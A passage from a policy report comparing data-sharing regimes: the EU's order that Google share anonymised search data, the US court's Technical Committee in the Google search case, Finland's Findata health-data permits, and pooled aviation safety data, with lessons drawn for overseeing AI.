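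Recipients may use the data only to develop and improve search. A chatbot company can use it to train the part of its system that finds web pages, but not the general-purpose model that writes the answers. The European Commission also forbids using the data for advertising, consumer profiling or systematic copying of Google's results.

Each recipient must keep the data in its own secure processing environment, separate from its other data, and delete it after 13 months. Ten recipients would therefore hold ten copies, which Graef and Prüfer's single pool would avoid. The Commission considered requests to keep the data on Google's systems, but rejected them because it had had trouble getting access there itself. An independent host might have solved both problems, but the EU has no data-sharing agency to act as one.

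The rules also address the risk that models memorise their training data, which Graef and Prüfer left largely unresolved. Before using a model, a recipient must test whether it reproduces the data in a way that could identify someone. The recipient runs the test itself and keeps the results. According to PPC Land, the audits cover the dataset and anything derived from it inside the closed environment, so they may not cover a model once it is part of the finished search engine.

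Before a company gets the full dataset, an independent auditor must check that it has credible plans for the data and suitable safeguards. A further audit within six months, and then one every year, tests whether the safeguards work in practice. The Commission can order extra audits if it suspects a problem.

The price must reflect Google's cost of sharing the data, plus a limited return on the capital this requires. Recipients split the common costs equally. If setting up the system cost €12 million and six companies were expected to join, each would pay €2 million, whatever its size. If Google reported twice the cost, each would pay €4 million, which would matter much more to a small search engine than to OpenAI.

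Each recipient can have the data for up to five years. The Commission intends the limit to encourage recipients to develop their own technology, but the limit fits poorly with Prüfer and Schottmüller's argument for sharing. When a recipient's five years end, Google can again improve its results more cheaply than the recipient can, unless the recipient has gained enough users to produce comparable data. The Commission can revisit the limit if it proves too short.

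### Could someone still identify the people searching?

The new method protects only the person who searches. If Alice looks up Bob, nobody should be able to tell that Alice did so, but Bob's name can stay in the data. The GDPR still applies to Bob's information, and the recipient is responsible for handling it lawfully.

Olejnik, a privacy researcher, objected that a query can pass the filter even if only one person has ever made it. In his example, the draft measures of April 2026 would release a query combining the name Pierre Smith with the word "cancer" if the name and the illness had each appeared in enough people's searches. The final measures keep that rule. He also warned that an attacker could get searches about a chosen person through the filter, presumably by having enough accounts search for the name. A minimum group of 1,000 users does not fully answer his objection, because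 the words in a query may suggest who typed them.

Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* counters that a unique query need not identify the person who typed it. Someone who sees the query about Pierre Smith cannot tell whether he, his sister or a colleague typed it. Tech Policy Press' *A Counterproposal to Google's Approach to Anonymizing Search Data*, which also recommends testing words separately, reports that the vast majority of queries with names concerned public figures. This argument is weaker for searches that hardly anyone but the named person would make, such as one about a private individual's pension. Desfontaines adds that an attacker who did identify someone would learn nothing useful, but sometimes the query itself contains the sensitive information.

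Both sides ran tests. Google said that its team had identified several people from the draft dataset in less than two hours. The Commission answered that Google had used 10 to 15 engineers, outside experts and a great deal of computing power over at least two months, and had picked out the worst cases. It considered the technical measures inadequate only if an attacker could do one of three things:

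- choose a particular person and have a significant chance of finding some of their searches with high certainty
- choose a random search and have a significant chance of identifying its author with high certainty
- identify many people with high certainty by fairly simple methods.

According to PPC Land, the Commission found that none of Google's examples met any of these tests.

The Commission's experts tried to work out which queries came from the same person. Linking queries in this way was the main danger in 2006, when AOL published search logs that gave each user a number, and readers identified one woman by putting her searches together. In one experiment, a language model proposed 30,000 groups of queries that might belong together, and the experts examined the five most sensitive. None of the five directly identified anyone, but that is a small sample.

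In another experiment, the chance of correctly linking queries on a similar topic was as low as 10% among 1,000 queries. For nearly identical queries, it was about 50% among 5,000. The experts' report had put this figure at 20%, an error that Google caught. The Commission argues that linking nearly identical queries reveals little, because a dangerous profile has to combine unrelated queries, and the experts did little better than guess when linking those.

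Google showed that an attacker can identify some people, and the Commission showed that finding a particular person, or a large number of people, would be difficult. Both findings can be true, but Google and the Commission disagree about which one matters under the law.

Google argues that data is not anonymous if someone can still identify users after the technical steps, and that a contract cannot make it anonymous. The users are not parties to the contract. The recipients have their own search logs, often about the same people, so they have the means and a reason to match the two sets of data. Neither Google nor the Commission could reliably detect a company that did this in secret. *A Single Standard for Anonymisation* (2026), from CIPL, a policy centre at a law firm, supports sharing search data but calls for the same standard of anonymisation under the Digital Markets Act and the GDPR.

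Talus (2026), writing to the Commission as chair of the European Data Protection Board, took a middle position on the April draft. She accepted that contracts could help with only the small risk left after strong technical measures, and said the overall risk had to be insignificant. She asked the Commission to monitor the results closely and noted that AI chatbots could create new ways to identify people. She also warned that the same measures might not be enough to anonymise data in other circumstances, so an AI supervisor could not simply copy them.

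Detection seems the most serious problem. Desfontaines argues that recipients will obey because they would otherwise lose valuable data and waste their investment, and Graef and Prüfer expected the same. But the threat of exclusion deters a company only if it expects to be caught. Audits of access logs might well reveal a large project to match two datasets, but they are less likely to catch one employee looking up a neighbour.

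Security critics add that every new recipient is another possible target, a point the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Proposed Measures on Search Data Sharing Raise Security Concerns* made about the draft. The Commission later tightened the measures, raising the minimum group from 50 to 1,000 users and using larger regions. These changes would reduce what hackers could get from a stolen copy, but not the number of copies.

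It is hard to tell how widely people share these concerns, because Google organised some of the response to the Commission's consultation. The company contacted more than 60 outside parties, at least 30 of which then made submissions or approached the Commission, and it paid several respondents to take part. The Commission says it judged every argument on its merits.

### Google still runs the system

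In Graef and Prüfer's terms, the Commission handles investigation and decision making, but enforcement is split. The Commission supervises, Google runs the technical system, and recipients hire auditors to check their own handling of the data.

| Work | Who does it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rules | Commission | EU courts |
| Choosing recipients | Google, using the Commission's criteria | Commission |
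| Anonymising and delivering data | Google | Commission |
| Calculating the price | Google, using the Commission's formula | Commission |
| Protecting data after delivery | Recipients | Independent auditors and the Commission |

*Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (Rijo, 2026) reports a complaint from DuckDuckGo, a search engine that hopes to receive the data. Its policy manager, Aurélien Mähl, says that recipients face strict audits while no outside auditor examines Google's filters or costs. DuckDuckGo has an interest in cheaper and fuller data, but the table supports its complaint. The Commission can audit Google's costs, but Google faces no regular independent audit like the one recipients must pass every year.

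Google's remaining choices could substantially affect how many queries are removed. Suppose the software that detects names misidentifies "rose garden" as one. The two words then have to pass the 50-user test together, which is harder than passing separately. Software that flags names too readily would therefore remove many harmless queries, and this would look like caution about privacy. The Commission has partly anticipated this problem by requiring Google to use publicly available software, explain its settings to the Commission, and tell recipients every quarter how much data each filter removed. A recipient could notice an unusually high figure, but it would need to see the missing queries to know whether Google had been right to remove them.

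The first dataset is good evidence against letting a firm that loses by sharing data choose how to share it. It is weaker evidence against letting the firm run a method that someone else has chosen, because nobody has yet seen how well Google does this. The Commission's long wait for test data suggests that supervision will be difficult while the Commission depends on Google for the raw data. The independent technological unit that Graef and Prüfer proposed would hold the data itself, so it could compare the records before and after filtering. It would still have to decide what "anonymised" means, a question that took up much of the Commission's proceedings.

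### What the data could reveal about AI

The new dataset will contain some of the information that an overseer of AI would want. It records what users did and also what Google displayed and where, including its chat-like AI Mode and its AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results. An investigator could use it to check, for example, whether people in poorer regions saw different results for the same question about loans. The dataset does not yet include Gemini, Google's chatbot, because the Commission left it for later talks.

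However, the rules do not allow recipients to carry out such an investigation. They may use the data only to improve search and cannot pass it to anyone else. A university or consumer organisation whose job is to look for unfair treatment could not apply for the data, because it does not run a search engine.

The anonymisation method would also cause problems if a supervisor used it for other kinds of records. A welfare office might have only 12 applicants with a certain disability in one region. Any rule that removes small groups would hide them, although a supervisor might need their cases to find out whether the office's software treats them badly. Letting a few approved investigators see fuller records in a closed system would probably be better for this purpose.

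### The court case and the January deadline

Google challenged the decision at the EU's General Court in September 2026 and asked for it to be suspended, according to The News International (2026). Google said the decision would force it to share private search history "without sufficient anonymization" (quoted in Schwartz, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, 2026). It also objects that users do not know enough about the sharing and have no chance to consent (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026).

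There is a reasonable case for a suspension because a court that later ruled for Google could order recipients to delete the data but could not undo a leak. But a suspension would prolong a delay that has lasted since 2024, and some small rivals might not survive the wait. No ruling on the request had been reported by early December.

The timetable still applies. Google had to finish the anonymised dataset by November, and it promised on its programme page to offer licence agreements from 17 September and data samples from 16 November. Neither Google nor the Commission appears to have confirmed publicly that the full dataset was ready on time. The final price is due in January 2027, when sharing must also begin. The Commission must evaluate the measures by July 2028, by which time recipients will have had at most 18 months to use the data.

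## The Technical Committee in the US Google search case

An American court has also ordered Google to share search data and appointed five experts to help carry out the order. These experts have the right to inspect Google's systems, question its staff and study its source code, whereas the European Commission had to wait months for Google's test data.

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search text advertising through exclusive deals with companies such as phone makers and browser developers. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) sets out his remedy, which lasts six years. It limits such deals to one year and requires Google to supply rivals with data and search results. Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

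### What Google has to supply

A rival that qualifies can get three things from Google:

- an outline of its web index, which gives each page's address, a spam score, and the dates when Google first saw and last visited the page
- the user data behind two of its ranking models, GLUE and RankEmbed, though not the models themselves
- syndication, which means that Google answers some of the rival's queries with its own search results.

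Google must provide the index and user data at marginal cost, the extra cost of supplying one more recipient. A rival can use syndicated results from Google for up to 40% of its US queries in the first year and a falling share over the next four, so that it has time to build its own search engine but cannot rely on Google permanently.

The judgment also covers the search index and syndication, which go beyond Graef and Prüfer's proposal to share only user data. It guarantees only two releases of user data, whereas the EU decision requires Google to process new data every day. The judge can order more releases, depending partly on how useful the data remains after privacy protections are applied.

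AI companies can also qualify to receive the data. Google (2025) called the plaintiffs' proposals on generative AI "vastly overbroad", and the judge narrowed them to products that answer questions on a wide range of topics. A chatbot company may use the data to improve its product but may not sell the data or pass it on without permission.

### Who sits on the committee

The federal government, a group of states led by Colorado, and Google each chose one standing member. MLex's *US judge signs off on committee overseeing Google search monopolization remedies* (2026) names them as Tammy Savage, Gerry Campbell and John Abowd. A majority of the three then chose the other two members, so the plaintiffs' choices could outvote Google's. According to Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*, they picked Dirk Bergemann, a Yale professor,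 and CJ Saretto, a technology executive at Axiom. Either side could object to a member only over expertise or conflicts of interest.

The committee's three standing members serve three-year terms, and the other two members serve for two and a half years. When a standing member's term ends, the side that chose them can seek their reappointment or replace them. A member who wants another term therefore has some reason to please that side, but Google chose only one of the five members.

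Unless the judge makes an exception, members may not have worked for Google or a competitor in the six months before their appointment, or served as an expert for either side in the case. They and their staff also may not work for Google or a competitor until a year after they leave. The U.S. Department of Justice and Google's *Joint Status Report* (2026) of 14 August proposes a list of 11 companies that would count as competitors, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, along with any company that had qualified for the data or applied for it. The committee needs experts in search and AI, and these rules temporarily bar them from working for many of their likely employers. A body that oversaw AI across a whole economy could find recruitment even harder.

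Committee members can examine and test Google's source code and algorithms after signing a confidentiality agreement. They can also interview employees, copy documents and demand data in whatever form they reasonably choose. Google pays the committee's reasonable costs. If Google disputes a bill, it has to set the money aside and prove the cost is unreasonable. The judge can impose sanctions if Google pays late.

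### What it recommends and who decides

The committee can find out a great deal about Google, but it makes few decisions itself.

| Matter | Committee's role | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Number of user data releases | Advises | Judge |
| Privacy protection for user data | Advises | Plaintiffs |
| Security standards for rivals | Recommends | Plaintiffs |
| Which rivals qualify | Advises and audits | Plaintiffs |
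| Syndication limits after the first year | Advises | Judge |
| Licence templates | Drafts them with the plaintiffs | Plaintiffs and committee submit them to the judge |
| Complaints about Google | Investigates and proposes action | Plaintiffs, who can go to the judge |

The committee can let a rival share or sell the data, for example to a partner in a joint venture. Google can challenge any recommendation before the judge.

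To qualify, a rival has to meet the security standards, accept regular audits, show a plan to invest and compete, and pose no risk to national security. It must requalify every year. The plaintiffs called this "unnecessary red tape", but the judge agreed with Google that an audit might come only after a company had already misused people's data.

A company can complain to the committee, the plaintiffs or Google's compliance officer. Google has 30 days to resolve or reject a complaint made to the officer, who reports the outcome to the committee and the plaintiffs. If the committee suspects that Google is breaking or evading the judgment, it must tell the plaintiffs immediately. The committee cannot fine Google or order it to change anything.

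### The argument over privacy and security

Google wanted to control how the data was anonymised. Under its draft judgment, Google would apply "adequate" techniques while trying to keep the data useful. Google also wanted the judge, rather than the plaintiffs, to decide whether a rival's security was good enough. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Google argued that the plaintiffs were taking decisions that belonged to the court. It also argued that the committee should keep to technical questions, because wider powers to investigate would bring back restrictions on Google that the judge had already rejected.

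Google has a legitimate interest in these decisions, since its users would probably blame it for a leak. But the judge gave the decisions to the plaintiffs, reasoning that the government enforces antitrust judgments and that doubts about a remedy should count against the company that broke the law. He also pointed out that Google had warned courts against becoming "central planners", which is hard to reconcile with asking a judge to rule on each rival's security.

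Google's first European dataset, which left out nearly all unique queries, supports his decision. But the plaintiffs are not neutral about privacy either. Their aim is to restore competition, and nobody on the committee specifically represents the people whose searches Google will share.

### The first months

The judge expected the committee to need a year to set itself up. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), dated 4 May, describes a slow start. The judge appointed the standing members on 21 January, but they could not begin work until 30 March because negotiating their contracts took more than two months. In the next five weeks they created a legal entity, hired a financial controller and a head of human resources, and found candidates for the last two seats.

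Google cooperated on some matters. It paid the first invoices within three weeks and produced documents about its existing syndication deals within four days. It was slower on others, sending a first draft of the source code agreement only in mid-April. Nobody had signed the agreement by the time of the report. On 2 April the plaintiffs forwarded Google the committee's request for advice on security rules and an interview with a knowledgeable employee. A month later, Google had provided neither. This could delay the data sharing, because the plaintiffs expected the committee to have a security plan in place before seeking the information it needed to assess privacy protections.

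The plaintiffs expected rivals to get data and syndicated results in late autumn 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest. User data could take longer, because Google has up to six months to build the privacy protections after the plaintiffs choose them. If the plaintiffs chose them in December 2026, Google could take until June 2027 to build them, a year and a half after the judgment.

Google and the plaintiffs also disagreed about how much Google should see of what other companies told the committee. In the U.S. Department of Justice and Google's *Joint Status Report* (2026) of 20 May, Google asked for all the material from outside companies that the committee had considered in making a recommendation. It argued that the recommendations affected its property rights and that it could not challenge them properly without the evidence. The plaintiffs wanted to give Google only the material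 the committee had relied on for important points, and to leave out anything repetitive. Some companies already worried that Google would find out they had spoken to the committee.

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) of 29 May, the judge mostly sided with the plaintiffs. He feared that companies would hold back information if Google automatically received it. He also held that Google was not entitled to the same disclosure after judgment as before trial, though it can still ask for more.

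Colorado's group wanted to keep rivals' business plans even from Google's outside lawyers. The judge chose the federal government's compromise, under which Google can seek a rival's plan if it believes in good faith that it needs the plan to assess whether that rival should qualify. He would settle any dispute about disclosure. He also ruled that if a company ignores a request to let more people at Google see its information, it loses its right to object.

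An AI overseer would have to balance similar needs. A software supplier might report a fault in a hospital's use of an AI system only if the hospital could not read the report, but the hospital would need to know enough about the accusation to answer it.

Other disputes followed. At a hearing in June, the judge said that Google deserved more information about the committee, May (2026) reported in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*. In July the parties began negotiating whether courts could compel the committee's staff to testify, according to the U.S. Department of Justice and Google's *Joint Status Report* (2026) from the end of that month. By mid-August they had agreed to propose banning such testimony except in cases of wilful misconduct, but they had not yet agreed on who would cover the staff's legal liability.

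### A blueprint for running the committee

*Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google Search Antitrust* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for the committee, written for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre. Its contributors include people from DuckDuckGo and the advertising company adMarketplace, which could benefit from strict enforcement.

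They want the committee to work like a small company, with an annual budget and its own engineers, privacy specialists, business analysts and lawyers. If it had to seek approval for each new expense, it could not respond quickly when Google resisted. They expect Google to comply formally while making the data less useful than it could be, and they suggest several ways to catch this early:

- Google's compliance officer would report every 60 or 90 days on matters such as how long each rival waited for data and what percentage of distinct queries Google left out.
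- Rivals and other affected groups would test Google's methods before the committee accepted them.
- The committee would treat a dispute over an essential service as a problem if it lasted more than 30 days without a strong reason. It could recommend daily penalties for delay or a pause in the six-year term.

The figure for missing queries would have exposed the main weakness of Google's first European dataset. Arnao and colleagues also warn that large technology companies often say they "do not keep this data" when the data might show a breach, so the committee should tell Google in advance what to record. A body overseeing AI could likewise tell organisations in advance what to record.

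The committee would invite competing proposals for protecting privacy and consult users' representatives, Google's rivals and specialists. It would look for a method under which attempts to identify someone would probably fail and would cost far more than they were worth. The blueprint also calls for data in nearly real time, which would help rivals answer queries about breaking news but might help an attacker link a search to something a person did that day.

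Much of this advice draws on the technical committee in the Microsoft antitrust case two decades ago. Its members worked on site at Microsoft, read source code, tested products and turned the judgment's broad terms into measurable targets. Arnao and colleagues consider it a success. The example is good evidence that such a committee can supervise a large technology company, but does not show how much the supervision increased competition.

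### What a court can and cannot provide

Google cannot dismiss the committee or cut off its funding. The committee is less independent of the plaintiffs, who approve its staff and budget and receive its reports, and the judge has said it exists to help them enforce the judgment.

A court order also backs the committee's work. If Google disobeys the order, the plaintiffs can ask the judge to hold the company in contempt and impose penalties. The judge can settle disputes quickly. For example, he ruled on access to other companies' information nine days after the parties submitted their final proposals.

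But a court can create such a committee only after someone has won a case. The Google case took more than five years from the first complaint to the final judgment, even with the federal government and most states as plaintiffs. People harmed by an AI system usually have far fewer resources and, as Cen and colleagues found, may never get the evidence they need to win.

The committee's mandate covers only Google and this judgment. Its members may see more of Google's algorithms than any recipient of the European data will, but they are not allowed to speak publicly about their work. If they noticed that Google's ranking system treated some users unfairly, they could not simply tell another regulator, because the judgment restricts who may see what they learn. They also could not compare Google's system with Microsoft's unless Microsoft chose to help.

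Even the six-year term is uncertain, because both sides have appealed. MLex's *Economists, scholars propose 'pay for half' remedy in US Google Search antitrust* (2026) reports that in August a group of scholars told the appeals court the remedies were too weak to let competitors enter the market, and proposed letting Google pay for default status on only a fraction of devices. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Amicus Brief* (2026) argues that the remedies have let Google use the gains from its illegal conduct to capture generative AI markets. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work Even if Company Stays*, thinks the remedies can succeed even if Google remains the market leader. The parties asked the appeals court to hear arguments as early as 9 December 2026, so a ruling is unlikely before 2027. If Google wins, the committee could lose its purpose before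 any rival has made much use of the data.

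## Health data permit authorities in Finland and the EU

In both search cases, Google prepares the data that its rivals receive. In Finland, a public authority called Findata prepares health and social records for others to use. Since 2020, it has taken records from the organisations that hold them, linked them and let approved users analyse them on closed computer systems. From March 2029, the European Health Data Space Regulation will require every EU member state to have a similar office, called a "health data access body".

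Findata is probably the closest existing equivalent to the pool that Graef and Prüfer proposed. But it usually assembles a new dataset for each project, and its users can look at individual records, whereas only algorithms would have access to the raw data in the pool.

### From application to result

An applicant needs a purpose that the law allows. Eduskunta's *Betänkande ShUB 15/2025 rd* (2025), a Finnish parliamentary committee report, lists seven: statistics, scientific research, development and innovation, teaching, managing services, supervising health and social care, and planning by public authorities.

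In Finland, developers who want data to train an AI system have to apply under one of the permitted purposes, because training is not a separate purpose. A research team can apply for individual patients' records. ICT&health's *Finnish success formula for secure data sharing in healthcare* describes a team at VTT, a Finnish research institute, that used such data to develop a quick way of recognising strokes. A company developing a product outside scientific research can get only aggregate statistics, such as the number of stroke patients in each age group, which are of little use for training a model. The text of the EU regulation in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197* (2025) explicitly allows research that includes training and testing algorithms, and forbids uses such as advertising or setting insurance terms.

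*Electrothermal bipolar vessel sealing devices*, a study of instruments used in cancer surgery, needed a permit from Findata as well as approval from Tampere University Hospital. The hospital approved the research in October 2020, and Findata approved the permit application in May 2023. The application has a 2022 file number, so the researchers waited at least four and a half months for the permit. They did not need the patients' consent, because Finnish law accepts the permit instead.

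Findata now has three months to decide on a complete application, and three more if the case is unusually demanding. The organisations that hold the records then have 30 weekdays to send them. Findata must deliver the linked data within 60 weekdays of granting the permit. Even if everyone meets the ordinary deadlines, a researcher may wait almost six months.

Before delivering data, Findata replaces names and identity numbers with codes. It uses different codes for each project, so two research teams cannot easily match their datasets. The researchers then work on the data in a secure processing environment, usually over a remote connection. The company or institution that runs the environment must check that the researchers meet the permit's conditions before giving them access.

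The limited computing power in these environments can constrain AI work. The largest standard machine on an older Statistics Finland price list, *Pricing of research data and services*, had 64 gigabytes of memory and eight processor cores. That is enough for most statistics but would be slow for training a large model on medical images. Statistics Finland also offered a high-performance machine. The University of Eastern Finland's *Act on the Secondary Use of Health and Social Data* guide tells researchers to work out early whether they will need one.

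### What may leave the closed system

Researchers can export only anonymous results. *Incidence and associated factors of medication-related osteonecrosis of the jaw*, a study of breast cancer patients, could not report exact numbers below five, so it gave some figures as ranges.

Readers can sometimes work out a hidden small number from the other numbers in a table. Suppose a table covers 40 patients, of whom 25 had no complications, 12 had minor ones and a hidden number had serious ones. A reader can subtract to find that the hidden number is 3. In such cases, the Tampere researchers also replaced the second-smallest number with a range.

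These rules work for tables, but they would not stop a trained model from reproducing a record it had memorised. The Finnish rules on exporting results contain no separate test for models. They let Findata issue more detailed instructions, and the expert group that advises Findata on anonymisation must include an AI specialist.

Findata used to be mainly responsible for anonymising results. Since May 2026, users have had to do this themselves and tell Findata before taking anything out. Findata decides how closely to check based on the risk. This should save time, but it relies more on researchers who are eager to publish.

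Findata can withdraw a permit. The EU regulation will add fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover for the worst breaches, such as trying to identify patients.

### Delays, prices and lost research

Findata built up a backlog in its first year, when it received 411 applications and made 265 decisions, according to its own slides. TEHDAS, an EU project that helped prepare the European Health Data Space, reports in its *Finland country visit factsheet* (2023) that waits had once reached 14 months but had fallen to an average of three to four months. Applying directly to a single organisation for its own data took two to three months, so by then the central route was not much slower.

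Findata's backlog seems to have kept shrinking in 2024, when it received 316 applications and made 340 decisions. These figures come from Quantify Research's *Quantify leads with most Findata permits issued in 2024* (2025), a summary of Findata's annual review by a firm that uses its data. The median processing time was 82 days, not counting the later wait for the data itself, and the fastest decision took 10 days. However, 183 of the decisions only amended existing permits, and 114 granted new ones. If the median includes amendments, which are probably simpler, new applicants are likely to have waited longer than 82 days.

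Researchers complain about the price as well as the delay. They pay Findata for the permit and for each hour it spends preparing the data, and they pay the organisations that extract the records. TEHDAS found that about 87% of access fees went to those organisations and 13% to Findata, so waiving Findata's fees would have made access only slightly cheaper. Researchers also pay to use the closed system. Under Statistics Finland's older price list, a standard machine cost €2,800 to €6,700 a year, plus €300 per user. A drug company can easily afford these sums, but they could prevent a doctor without a grant from testing an idea.

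*European health regulations reduce registry-based research* (Brück, Sanmark and colleagues, 2024) describes two surveys from 2021. Of 430 doctors, 79% said that getting a permit had become more complex, 64% that research cost more and 55% that projects were delayed. Because of these problems, 42% had decided not to start a study. In the other survey, commissioned by the health ministry, 260 respondents reported that the new law had made it no simpler to apply or to combine registers. Both surveys were done when the backlog was worst, and people with grievances may have been more likely to answer.

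Brück and colleagues also tried to estimate how much research the law had prevented. They projected from earlier trends that four university hospitals would have approved about 587 permits for register research in 2023. The hospitals actually approved 234. Findata granted another 99, of which the researchers attributed 78 to those hospitals, leaving a shortfall of 275 permits, or 47%.

This probably exaggerates the decline. In their chart of yearly totals, Brück and colleagues count a Findata permit once for every hospital it covers, but they count it only once when estimating the shortfall. These permits cover between 2.2 and 2.6 university hospitals on average, so counting them once per hospital throughout would reduce the shortfall to between 26% and 31%. Researchers may also have combined several small studies into one large application, as the paper acknowledges, and the law took effect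 just as the pandemic began.

A fall of more than a quarter would still be serious. Permit numbers did not clearly drop after the GDPR took effect in 2018, which suggests that the extra Finnish procedures did more damage than European privacy law. Brück and colleagues blame rules that treat every project alike, whatever its risks. The figures do not measure what patients gained in privacy, so they cannot show whether the Finnish law did more good than harm.

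### Finland loosens central control

The parliamentary committee concluded that people had found the central model rigid and problematic. Companies were an exception because they preferred one application to several. The reform therefore keeps Findata, but since 1 May 2026 applicants who want records from several public organisations have been able to apply either to Findata or to each organisation separately. Findata still decides on data from private providers and from Kanta, the national store of patient records.

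If the organisations decide separately, they can choose one of themselves to combine the data, and Findata combines it if they cannot agree. Experts told the committee that it may then be hard to judge what the combined data would reveal. For example, a hospital might reasonably release diagnoses and a pension institute work histories, but together these could identify a patient with a rare lung disease who is the only retired diver in town.

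Before the reform, no closed system outside Finland had passed the Finnish audit, so foreign research partners had to work inside Finnish systems. Findata can now make exceptions if the risks are small, the protection is adequate and a Finnish research organisation takes part. Some experts objected that the law sets no precise security standards for the foreign systems.

The reform requires fees to be transparent but does not lower them, as Dittmar & Indrenius' *The reform of the Finnish Act on the Secondary Use* points out. It may speed up permits, but it is too recent for much evidence to exist. Smaller regional health authorities will need new staff and skills to handle applications, and the 2026 budget proposed only €1 million for all the regions together.

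Demokraatti's *Kysely* (2026) reports that about 80% of respondents to a survey for Findata and the health ministry favoured the reuse of health data. But about 85% thought people should be able to decide who uses their data, for example for commercial purposes. Under the new arrangements, someone who has used several health services may have to object to each one separately. The committee wants the government to consider a single national service for objections.

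### The European timetable

The EU regulation entered into force in March 2025, and its main stages are as follows:

- By March 2027, the Commission must set the requirements for secure processing environments, and the regulation starts to apply in general.
- In March 2029, the rules on reuse start to apply to most kinds of health data.
- In March 2031, they extend to the remaining kinds.

Finland's health ministry says the country is ahead of most others because its law already resembles the regulation. Brück and colleagues name only France's Health Data Hub and Denmark's statistics office as having comparable responsibilities. But Finland has to change its law again, and the government planned to send parliament a bill in autumn 2026.

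Permit authorities may reach different decisions under the same rules. *User journeys in cross-European secondary use of health data* found that authorities in Norway and France both tried to keep the data to the minimum needed, but Norway looked at how detailed each variable was, while France concentrated on reducing the number of people in the sample. A team training one model on records from both countries could therefore get coarse data about many Norwegians and detailed data about few French people. Researchers could use such differences to compare how well the national bodies work.

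Bruegel (2025), a think tank in Brussels, calls the regulation's rules "an almost-ideal governance regime" for reusing and pooling health data, and recommends them for other industries. Sitra, Finland's public innovation fund, instead judges what has happened under similar rules. It complains in its *Proposal* that separate data stores and "rigid permitting processes" keep the country from using its data for AI. Other industries would do well to look at Finland's early waiting times before copying the model.

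### Could it handle search data?

Findata's staff analyse data for applicants only when someone requests aggregate statistics. These requests are a small part of its work and accounted for 22 of its decisions in 2024. Graef and Prüfer doubted that Findata's method would work for very large datasets, because its staff analysed the data for applicants, but permit holders run their own analyses, so the size of the dataset need not overwhelm the staff.

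Checking the models would be harder to scale up than assembling the data. If 100 search companies trained algorithms in a pool and each wanted to take out an updated version every week, the agency would have to examine 5,200 models a year, while Findata made 340 decisions in 2024. The agency would need automatic tests for most models, with people examining only the riskiest. Assembling the data would be easier than in Finland, because a few companies would send the same kinds of records every day, whereas Findata has to link different registers for each project.

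So Graef and Prüfer were right that Findata's procedures would not suit a search engine, but mostly wrong about why. The procedures could suit AI oversight better, because an investigator checking whether a hospital's software treats patients fairly can usually wait a few months for reliable data.

### What Findata could learn about AI

A permit authority can see who wants to train a model, for what purpose and on which records. Under Finnish law, Findata and the organisations that release data must keep a description of how they made each dataset and what final results they released. If a stroke model later performed badly for elderly people in Lapland, an investigator could find out whether its training data included many of them.

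The reform makes this picture less complete, because more decisions will be made outside Findata. A hospital that uses only its own records already grants its own permit. Since January 2026, the law has also excluded clinical investigations of medical devices, according to Fimea's *Amendments to the Act on the Secondary Use* (2025). Some diagnostic AI counts as a medical device, so Findata may never learn what data was used to test it. A hospital also doesn't need a permit from Findata to buy a model that a foreign company trained on foreign patients.

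Findata's one advantage over both search schemes is that the law lets authorities use the data for supervision. A health inspector could compare patients' outcomes before and after hospitals introduced a model, but would first have to find out which hospitals used it and when. Registers of diagnoses, treatments and prescriptions would not show what the model had recommended for each patient or whether the doctor had agreed. Hospitals would have to start recording this, preferably in the same format, before a permit authority could supply it.

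## Shared safety data in aviation

Aviation already keeps the kind of records that hospitals would need to start keeping about AI. Flight recorders store what each aircraft did, and pilots, engineers and controllers report what went wrong. US airlines have pooled much of this data since 2007, and EU law requires aviation staff to report dangerous events. These schemes are meant to prevent accidents, and they show when organisations will reveal their own failures and what happens to the information afterwards.

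### The American pool

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme with the industry. Airlines volunteer flight-recorder data and safety reports from their crews and maintenance staff. ASIAS also receives reports from air traffic controllers.

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data. Under ASIAS's published principles, each supplier still owns its data, no other participant can open it directly, and nobody may use it for punishment. MITRE removes names and combines the sources, so analysts can read a pilot's account of a difficult landing beside the flight recorder's figures for the same flight. Airlines can compare their own figures with an anonymous average.

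The ban on direct access applies to the FAA too, because government is one of the participants. The FAA might learn from the pool that steep approaches are becoming more common at an airport, but it could not look up which airline flies them. It would have to find that out through its ordinary inspections.

For years an Executive Board of airlines, unions, manufacturers and government agencies approved each analysis. The United States Aerospace Safety Team is now responsible for making sure everyone follows the terms. Even accident investigators have only limited access. Under a 2012 agreement, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, gained the right to request summaries case by case, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation. The agreement covers only accidents in the United States involving American airlines.

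NBAA, the trade association for business aviation, calls MITRE a trusted third party in *Sharing Aviation Safety Data Is a Good Thing* (2017). MITRE is more clearly independent of the airlines than of the government, since the FAA funds ASIAS and MITRE runs research centres for federal agencies.

When analysts notice a possible hazard, a working group assesses it and passes its findings to a national safety team. That team can enter the hazard in a register and ask for a deeper study. Joint government and industry teams then propose measures, which airlines adopt voluntarily because nobody in this process can order them to make changes. ASIAS tracks whether the hazard declines.

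### Voluntary and compulsory sharing in Europe

The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) leads a similar pool called Data4Safety. EASA (2024) counted 59 members, including airlines, airports, national authorities, Airbus, Boeing and associations of pilots and controllers. They contribute flight data, safety reports and air traffic data. Boards representing every type of member choose the topics to study. The first two topics in the current phase were wrongly set altimeters and poor take-off performance (EASA 2024).

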